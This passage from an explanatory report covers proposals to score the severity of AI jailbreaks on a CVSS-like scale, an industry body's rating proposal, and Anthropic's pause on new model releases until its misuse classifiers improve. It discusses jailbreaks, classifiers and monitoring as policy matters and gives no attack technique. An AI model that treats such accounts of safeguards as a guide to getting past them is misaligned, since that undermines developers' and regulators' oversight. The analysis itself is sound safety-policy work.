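The framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that problems nobody can fully solve need a standard way to discuss severity, which the software industry took two decades to learn. Even with a standard scale, Gleave's complaint would hold if the developer alone chose the comparison models and assigned the scores.

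By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. The system was still a proposal, and an industry rating would not by itself bind a government deciding whether to restrict a model.

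### The release pause in late 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was itself holding back new models because of its classifiers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this as one of several costly delays the company had accepted for safety. According to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

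The pause applies to general release, and that passage gives no end date. It is separate from the six-week delay in CyberScoop's headline, which concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company moved the next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

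Anthropic's position in November is consistent with its argument in June. It had objected to withdrawing a released model over a jailbreak that gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, whereas the pause covers new models that could give them much more. A classifier that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor, even if attackers get past it no more often, because each successful attack gives them more help.

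The quoted passage does not specify what standard the classifiers must meet. It could be a maximum number of successful attacks, a minimum number of expert hours or a limit on severity. Without knowing which, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic ends the pause for the right reason. Outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, may be able to judge this better than the public because Anthropic has given them "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei also suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted, which would give the government the kind of legal process Anthropic had said was missing in June.
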